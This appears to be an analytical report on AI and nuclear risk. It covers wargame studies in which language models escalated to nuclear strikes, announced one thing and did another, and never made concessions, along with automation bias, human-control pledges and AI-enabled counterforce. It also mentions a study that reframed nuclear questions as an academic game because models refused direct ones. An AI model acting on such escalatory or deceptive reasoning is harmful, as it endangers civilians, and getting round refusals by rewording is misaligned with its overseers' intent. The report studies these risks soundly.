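While the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced. Once it reached nuclear levels of escalation, it mostly went further than it had announced. It often threatened the enemy's cities but never attacked them. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. It was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did on the fourth turn of a game in which its briefing warned of an imminent enemy strike.

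The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. Without one, its highest action in a typical game was 175, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, and opponents came to take advantage of its restraint. With a deadline, the typical maximum was 900. In one game over mining rights, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule raised a lower choice to 1000.

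In roughly 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action chosen was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 7 per cent of decisions. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after a quarter of all nuclear-level actions, and after only 14 or 18 per cent (the paper gives both figures) of those at 450 or above. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts raised the possibility of doing so.

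### What the 95 per cent figure means

Press coverage of the tournament focused on one figure but differed on what it measured. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the 95% as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that the models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in nearly all simulations.

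Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and it gives the same figure for games with "tactical nuclear use". With 21 games, each figure means 20. But the second count covers everything at 450 or above, including the options at 850 and 950, which are threats. The paper mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with an actual nuclear strike seems to be between 17 and 20.

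Axios is therefore roughly right about nuclear use, and the university's headline is accurate but understated. Both figures are shares of games, however, and a game counts if a side reaches the threshold once in up to 40 turns. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, only once by deliberate choice.

### Did the game reward escalation?

The rules of Payne's simulation largely rewarded escalation. The side that chooses the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and territory decides the winner. Nuclear strikes wear down both armies, but civilian deaths don't lower either side's score. A side that makes a concession can only lose territory unless its opponent concedes even more. Payne finds it "somewhat alarming" that no model made a concession, but a sensible human player who wanted to win might not have made one either.

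The menu also left out the usual way of ending a crisis, a trade in which each side gives something up, which is how Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the Cuban missile crisis. It did offer withdrawals and a ceasefire proposal.

The rules did not dictate the result, though, since GPT-5.2 held back under the same rules and lost. Real crises can also favour whichever side is willing to run more risk, which is the idea behind Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". The tournament is fair evidence that these models will escalate very far when escalation helps them win, but poor evidence of how they would behave if a nuclear strike counted as a disaster for the side that launched it.

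The effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate, as Payne acknowledges, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. According to one briefing, the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate. According to another, when the alternative is national annihilation, "all options must be considered". These instructions might have led GPT-5.2 to escalate further even without a deadline. But it also reached nuclear levels, and won every time, in the contest over mining rights and in a Berlin-style standoff, where the briefings did not threaten national destruction. The prospect of certain defeat at a fixed time therefore probably had some effect of its own. A better test would be to run the same scenario many times with and without a deadline.

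### The same model under other questions

Two later studies tested GPT-5.2 in other ways. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to make a single decision as advisers to a nuclear-armed country. The country was in the last round of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A nuclear launch would win the game immediately. The prompt included a demand for victory and no mention of casualties.

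*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) took a more neutral approach. Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 76 crisis scenarios with real nuclear states as the decision-makers, and asked eight models to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
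|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | 17% of games (450 or above) |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear power for 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games (450 or above) |
| Touchent | Make the final move against a defenceless rival | 93–100% of runs |

Part of this spread comes from counting different things. For example, a model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing a nuclear strike on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. But that cannot explain the whole range. Whoever writes the scenario can strongly influence the result, so readers can learn little from a headline about what "AI" does in a nuclear crisis unless they also see the prompt.

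Seemingly harmless details in a prompt can affect a model's decision. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when its side was already winning comfortably. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt but an instruction to analyse in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent, and the model's reasoning often mentioned moral costs and civilian lives. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A government that asked directly might get no recommendation, although its own staff could reword the question in the same way.

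The most reassuring results come from Jensen and colleagues, who found that every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of crisis answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The researchers asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

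The benchmark also shows that limiting models to a fixed set of answers can distort results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. A model that appears uncooperative in a yes-or-no test may therefore be willing to cooperate when it can negotiate terms.

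### Can users calm the models down?

If prompts can make a model more aggressive, they should also be able to make it less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, to rerun the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' experiment. They tried changes that an official with no technical training could make.

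Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 per cent, and lowering it almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent. Asking it to consider how to avoid unintended responses from adversaries cut the score by 28 per cent, and asking it to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

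The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a model's default behaviour is not fixed. The model was told to think about de-escalation, so it is unsurprising that it de-escalated, and the study did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals. Even with the best prompt, the escalation score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it, so the countries still ended more hostile than their average of 2.8. Elbaum and Panter call Mistral-7B a hard test because they expected it to escalate more than the earlier models. However, its average without any intervention was 6.4, far below the 20.9 that Rivera and colleagues recorded for GPT-3.5.

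A low temperature also makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is calm. Of the models Jensen and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in crises and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

### From simulated leaders to human ones

Newer versions have replaced the models Payne tested, as he expected they soon would. No one seems to have published a rerun of his tournament on the stronger models released later in 2026. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark appeared in August but tested GPT-5.2 and others of its generation. Newer models are not necessarily more restrained. In Touchent's experiment, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in at most a third of English runs, while the more powerful GPT-5.2 launched in all of them. Restraint appears to depend more on how a company trains a model than on how capable the model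 is.

The absence of a human leader limits these experiments more than the age of the models does. In all of them, the model's choice was final. None gave AI advice to a president or a general and measured whether it changed the decision, which Jensen and colleagues list as future work. The effect would depend on whether officials deferred to the advice and on how leaders themselves respond to a crisis. Payne suggests that fear held Kennedy and Khrushchev back in 1962 and that models have no equivalent. He also considers the possibility that human restraint is weaker than it looks and has never been tested under enough pressure. The escalation rate in a simulation therefore can't be used as the probability that a real crisis would become a nuclear war.

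Such experiments are much more useful for testing a particular system before a ministry relies on it. Testers can repeat a question, reword it, change the country, and add or remove a deadline. If the answer swings between diplomacy and a nuclear threat, the system is a bad adviser whichever answer is right, because a staff officer who wants a particular recommendation can keep asking until they get it.

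Deadlines deserve the most attention in these tests because officials would be most tempted to consult a fast adviser when they had only minutes to decide, and they would naturally tell it about the time limit. Payne's deadlines marked the end of a contest rather than a missile's arrival, but nothing in GPT-5.2's behaviour in his games without deadlines suggested how it would behave when time was running out.

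## Does a human in the loop prevent catastrophe?

The language model's choice was final in the simulated crises, but in a real crisis a person would have to approve the use of nuclear weapons. Many officials regard this requirement as the main safeguard against a nuclear war caused by AI. They reason that a machine's error cannot start a nuclear war because a person can refuse to approve the launch.

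Human approval works as a safeguard only if the person is likely to notice the machine's error. That person needs time to think, information from another source, the authority to refuse, and a tendency to doubt what the screen shows. If any of these is missing, approval can become a formality. These conditions mattered greatly in two real cases, one in which an officer caught the machine's error and one in which soldiers did not.

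### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko, a new Soviet satellite network that watched American missile fields, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Relations with Washington were very bad, and three weeks earlier Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

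Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would fire hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the satellite system was new and flawed, and that the ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had been only about 50 per cent sure. No missiles arrived. The satellite had registered sunlight on clouds as launches, as NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines* recounts.

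In 2013 Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. The others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed any of them would have passed the alarm on. If he was right, the outcome depended on who happened to be on shift.

The popular claim that Petrov saved the world may exaggerate his part. He controlled no missiles, and his report would have gone to the General Staff and then to the country's leader. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that they would probably have waited for more evidence. In that case, several people and a second set of sensors could still have kept the false alarm from leading to a launch.

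### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not easily check with other units. A British inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

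On 2 April another Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, reconstructs the accident in his book *Army of None* (2018). The battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. Headquarters ordered the crew to bring the launchers from standby to ready. The soldiers supervising the system did not realise it was about to fire, but it was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

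Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, set off by an error in an automated aid and made worse by the army's habit of relying on automatic settings. The crews should have been more doubtful, given how far coalition flights outnumbered missiles. A Pentagon advisory board later counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and only nine ballistic missiles that Patriot units engaged.

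| What the person needs | Petrov | The crew that shot down the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several minutes | About one minute |
| Independent information | Ground radars, and a sense of what a real first strike would look like | Very little, without a link to other units |
| Authority to refuse | He could report a malfunction | They could hold fire |
| Disposition to doubt | An engineer who distrusted a new system | Soldiers trained to recognise threats |

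Petrov and the Patriot crew both had the authority to refuse, which is the only one of these conditions that a promise of human control directly guarantees. But the crew believed that a missile was heading for them and that hesitation might kill them, whereas Petrov lost little by waiting a few minutes for the radars. A leader who expects to lose the country's missiles or communications within minutes is closer to the crew's position. A secure second-strike capability therefore also makes human judgement more useful, because it gives the leader time to wait.

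People can also be wrong to doubt the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that answer under extreme stress.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

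A more recent case involved AI and two nuclear powers. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military began planning a response to an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false because an analyst who had used AI had misidentified the cargo. CNN revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that American forces had prepared to intercept the ship.

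Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that military planes were already in the air before anyone discovered the error, and that one of CNN's sources thought it had "almost started a war". Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. This claim goes further than the evidence, because CNN did not establish how the analyst had used AI or how anyone found the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from.

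People were in the loop throughout. Someone eventually caught the error, which counts in favour of human control. But the commanders who planned the operation were judging a report, and they couldn't tell from reading it that it contained a false claim.

### Experiments on trusting a machine

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who monitored a system without help with people who had a very reliable, but not perfect, automated aid. The people without the aid did better. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* quotes the researchers' description of two kinds of error among those who had it. They missed events when the aid failed to point them out (errors of omission), and they followed its wrong recommendations even though their training and other, fully accurate indicators contradicted it (errors of commission). Giving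 an officer an independent source of information is therefore not enough to prevent these errors, because the officer may stop looking at it.

Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to war. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide within seven or ten seconds whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

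People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people who knew somewhat more and 16 per cent among those with the strongest background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

These percentages measure how often people switched, whether or not they were right to. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. The figure for the most knowledgeable people is also based on only 25 of the 9,000 participants, those who answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

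In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture would give the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent.

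The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and treats this as a sign of distrust. That figure is probably misleading. The AI was right in only about half the trials, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. It seems more likely that many of them kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

The result for wrong advice suggests that officers can learn to resist a machine's errors. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that such training could be effective, but that the cadets' preparation was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets also scored 77 per cent during practice, against 52 for the public, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

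Participants probably found it easier to resist bad advice because they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, whereas an officer in a warning centre usually sees the machine's assessment first. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6). Kahn and colleagues regard this as sensible, and in ordinary life it would be, but in the experiment the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. Officers would similarly have to rely on what a contractor or a testing office told them about a warning system.

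Better machines can make people less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more accurate machine can still be safer, but the gain in safety may be smaller than the gain in accuracy. Suppose an old warning system produces ten false alarms over some period and its officers catch nine of them. A new system produces only one, but its officers trust it so much that they would catch it just half the time. The new system produces a tenth as many false alarms, but the average number that get past the officers falls only by half, from one to 0.5.

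### Over-trust, under-trust and calibration

Horowitz's three stages of trust in a new technology (too much, too little and about right) would each affect early warning differently.

In the first stage, which Horowitz calls the automation bias period, officers might believe a false alarm because they assume the machine has already ruled out mistakes. A government might also cut the number of watch officers or remove them altogether, leaving nobody in Petrov's position. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage for strategic stability.

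The second stage is a trust gap, in which the technology has improved but earlier failures have made people wary. The danger is that leaders will ignore a system that could have helped them, for example by showing that a warning from an older sensor was false. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, because some remaining suspicion protects against automation bias.

Horowitz calls the third stage calibration. He expects accidents from misplaced trust to be least likely at this stage, and thinks training and everyday experience with AI will help people reach it.

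A simple calculation shows what calibration would require of a warning officer. Suppose that a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks. How far an officer should believe an alarm then depends on how often the system gives false ones and how likely an attack was in the first place. With invented numbers, the chance that an alarm is real is:

| | Calm period (1 in 1,000,000 chance of attack in a given hour) | Severe crisis (1 in 1,000) |
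|---|---|---|
| One false alarm every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) | 9% | 99% |
| One false alarm every 10 million hours (about 1,100 years) | 91% | 99.99% |

With the less reliable system, an officer should doubt an alarm in a calm period but believe the same alarm in a crisis. The officer therefore has to judge the political situation, which the sensors don't measure. This also makes a false alarm more convincing during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

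Experience could not establish the figure assumed in the second row of the table. No military can run a system for 1,100 years to see how often it fails, and simulated attacks may differ from real ones in ways the designers have not imagined. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when enemies have more reason to interfere with sensors. Calibration seems achievable for software that identifies tanks, because soldiers soon find out whether it was right. It is much harder for nuclear warning, where officers may see a few false alarms in a career and no real attack. Frequent updates would make it harder still, because experience with one version of a model is an imperfect guide to the next.

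### What governments have promised

In August 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised, in a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop", again only for actions "critical" to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons and to carrying out that decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

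Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some statement of this kind, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026:

| State | Main statements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 working paper and posture review, reaffirmed in May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decision |
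| Britain | June 2022 defence AI strategy, 2022 working paper | Political control of nuclear weapons "at all times", and informing and carrying out decisions |
| France | 2022 working paper, cited again in 2026 | Informing and carrying out decisions |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States, November 2025 white paper | The decision to use nuclear weapons, and human control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
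| Russia | 2026 report to the treaty's review conference | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement |
| India | February 2026 speech | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use |
| Israel, North Korea | None listed | |

The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 working paper also covers actions that inform that decision, but it does not explain which actions are "critical" or what counts as "involvement". For example, an officer who reads an AI-written summary and forwards it is involved in some sense.

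The US Congress has endorsed a narrower version. Its defence act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but this wording does not mention the information used to make those decisions. In a May 2026 statement, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions, and it left out the word "critical". Read literally, this is the broadest of the American promises, but nobody has published rules for applying it.

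Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the 2022 working paper never mentions AI. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on military AI by October 2024. A draft of the declaration contained the same promise about nuclear weapons, but the final text does not mention them.

States disagree even about the phrase "meaningful human control". Pakistan supports it, while Russia opposes putting it into international agreements because it has no clear definition in international law. The fact sheet found no agreed limits on how states may use AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle. Trump and Xi have since agreed to a wider dialogue on AI.

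### AI in warning and advice

A state could keep its promise to leave the launch decision to a person and still rely heavily on AI. Suppose one program combines satellite and radar data into a warning, a second summarises intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and a third ranks possible responses. An officer briefs the president, who makes the decision, as Biden and Xi agreed a person should. But if the second program used the first one's warning as evidence, the president may hear the same error twice and take it for independent confirmation.

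John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, considers this kind of influence more worrying than a machine with launch authority. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), a speech he gave in September, he argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe. In a 2025 article, he explains that this is hard to control because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many conventional sensors and networks also feed into them. An error in one could spread to others, and leaders might not know that AI had played any part.

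AI could also impair a leader's judgement without making a factual error. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that it could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry that leaders could mistake a language model's statistical prediction for a reasoned judgement, because the model writes as if it had weighed the evidence. Leaders may also feel less responsible for a war that a machine recommended.

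It is unclear how far this has gone inside nuclear forces. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They saw some progress, such as AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but more interest in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They called China's agreement with the United States a valuable first step that needed much more work. However, Kimball (2026) reports in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that in March the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said AI was now "integral" to its mission because it helped analyse vast streams of data. These statements can both be true, because AI can be essential to a command's daily analysis without having any part in launching a missile. But leaders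 also rely on that daily analysis for their picture of the enemy.

Others think the fear of deference is exaggerated. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives or to follow a machine's advice blindly. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered handing over the decision. The argument is persuasive for a president who receives advice labelled as coming from AI, but less so for an analyst or watch officer several levels below, whose conclusions may reach the president without that label.

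*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) makes a stronger case for using AI. Robert Peters, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, agrees that people should never let AI choose targets or decide on nuclear use, but he wants military planners to use it to predict how an enemy would react. He imagines a model that estimates China's response to a conventional American strike on a naval base on Hainan island. It might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict such reactions better than people can.

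Planners already have to guess how foreign leaders will react, and their guesses have often been poor. A forecast showing a 12 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation might stop a commander who had assumed there was none. But no two nuclear powers have ever fought a large war, so nobody can check whether events to which a model gives a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. Jensen and colleagues also found that language models often changed their answer when given the same crisis question again. A planner who sees "10 per cent" cannot know whether another run would have produced 3 or 30 unless someone repeats the runs and shows the spread.

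Most proposals for strengthening human control try to give the person better information. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the American Nuclear Threat Initiative, calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its nuclear systems for failures that AI might introduce. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI, which produces text or images, has contributed to an assessment used in nuclear planning. With such a rule, the officers who planned to intercept the Chinese ship might have known to ask what else supported the report, but they would still have needed time to ask and a source that did not depend on the same analyst.

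## Could AI make a disarming first strike possible?

An officer who doubts a missile warning can risk waiting for more evidence only if the country could still retaliate after an attack. Its ability to retaliate depends on whether an enemy could find and destroy its nuclear forces first. Strategists call an attack on weapons and command systems, rather than on cities, a counterforce strike. If AI made counterforce strikes reliable enough to disarm a major nuclear power, it would remove the main reason to expect nuclear deterrence to hold.

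### Why silos became easier to destroy

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that computers had already weakened the foundations of deterrence. States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers, by hiding and moving them, and by having many of them. Lieber and Press think accurate missiles have made silos and bunkers less protective, better sensors have made hidden and mobile weapons easier to find, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer weapons for an attacker to destroy.

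*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article for the Belfer Center, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead's chance of success were independent of the other's, about 166 silos would survive on average at the 1985 rate and two at the 2017 rate.

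AI contributed little to the improvement in missile accuracy, which came from better guidance and more precise submarine navigation. Silos do not move, so an attacker doesn't need AI to find them. The defender can still save the missiles inside by launching on warning, which is one reason the United States keeps that option.

AI matters more for weapons that are protected by being hidden, such as mobile missiles and submarines. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think that radar satellites, drones and faster data processing have since made hiding harder than ever. They also point out that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. They think the strongest countries can still protect their forces, but weaker ones with small arsenals will struggle.

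### Finding and hitting a mobile missile

To destroy a missile launcher that moves by road, an attacker has to see it, recognise it and hit it before it drives away. AI would help most with recognising it.

Watching the ground from space has become much cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, so they can work over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a network of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could have produced detailed images of a given place only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now has radar satellites that cost $5–10 million each. Each covers far less ground than those in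 the 2007 study, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small ones could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

Someone then has to find a few launchers among all the other vehicles in those images. If there were a million other vehicles for every launcher, software that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 would produce about 100 false targets for every real one. There would be fewer false targets if analysts could confine the search to roads near known bases. An experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles did well until testers changed the viewing angle and showed it several missiles at once. It was then right about 25 per cent of the time, while reporting a 90 per cent success rate.

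That test dates from 2021 or earlier, and image recognition has improved greatly since. Some of Fetter and Sankaran's other evidence on AI has also held up poorly, including a 2020 forecast that the computing demands of deep learning would make further progress unsustainable. Their better argument, which does not depend on how good the software is, is that a country can keep its best disguises and decoys out of sight until a war, so the attacker cannot train or test its software against them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like a common articulated lorry. Even the sharpest satellite image would have shown no difference between it and the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads.

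Even after finding a launcher, the attacker has to hit it. Suppose the last reliable sighting comes 30 minutes before a warhead arrives, and the launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour. It could then be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, which is slightly larger than Luxembourg. If one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres (an assumption for illustration), the attacker needs at least 36 warheads to cover that area, and more because the blasts must overlap to leave no gaps.

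| Time since last sighting | Distance the launcher could travel | Area to search or destroy | Minimum number of warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 km | 79 sq km | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 sq km | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,827 sq km | 36 |
| 40 minutes | 40 km | 5,027 sq km | 64 |

The circle a mobile launcher could reach grows in area with the square of the time it has to move, so delay makes the attacker's task much harder. AI could cut the minutes that people spend recognising a launcher and choosing a weapon, but long-range ballistic missiles would still take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. The circle is an upper limit, since real launchers have to follow roads or drive slowly across country. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose among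 roads or leave them.

The attacker could instead keep watching and send the missile a new position during its flight. The United States has avoided giving its nuclear missiles this ability, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert a warhead. Its ballistic warheads also cannot steer once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes a similar objection. Horowitz points out that an attacker would have to track all the launchers across a large country at once and pass their positions to weapons that could arrive in time.

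An armed drone already circling nearby would avoid most of this delay, as the first row of the table shows. This seems the most plausible way for AI to make mobile missiles vulnerable, because a drone that recognises its own target needs no distant headquarters to direct it. The drone would still have to survive over enemy territory. Cyberattacks could help, as they reportedly did in 2007 when Israel disrupted Syria's air defences before bombing a reactor. But Syria is small and its defences were weak, and Fetter and Sankaran describe drones built to penetrate strong defences as still experimental.

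### Finding a submarine

AI could help a navy decide where to search for submarines, pick out a faint signal from background noise and predict where a submarine will go next. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research project that aimed to collect ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people can. But the software can only interpret what sensors detect, and the sea absorbs or hides most signals.

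American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of targets in Russia. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a magnetic sensor that can detect a submarine five kilometres away, a generous assumption because conventional magnetic sensors can detect a well-protected hull only within a few hundred metres. Each sensor would cover about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area continuously would take nearly four million of them. Scanning it once a day would take 10,000 aerial drones in constant flight, comparable to the number of commercial aircraft in the air at any moment, or 100,000 underwater drones, comparable to the number of ships at sea. A submarine moving at only five knots could travel more than 200 kilometres between daily scans.

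Satellites are unlikely to find the submarines that other sensors miss. A fast submarine near the surface makes small waves that radar might detect if the operator already knew where to look, but one moving at five knots 100 metres down makes no detectable waves.

Watching a narrow passage would be easier. British and Chinese submarines have to go through known chokepoints to reach the open ocean, and a line of sensors across a chokepoint might detect them. Horowitz thinks even this would take so many sensors that a navy would have to wait for better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. An underwater drone following a submarine from the chokepoint would need to be quiet and have great endurance, and it would struggle to report back because communication under water is difficult. Fetter and Sankaran think that only a nuclear-powered drone could keep up, and that the submarine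 could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

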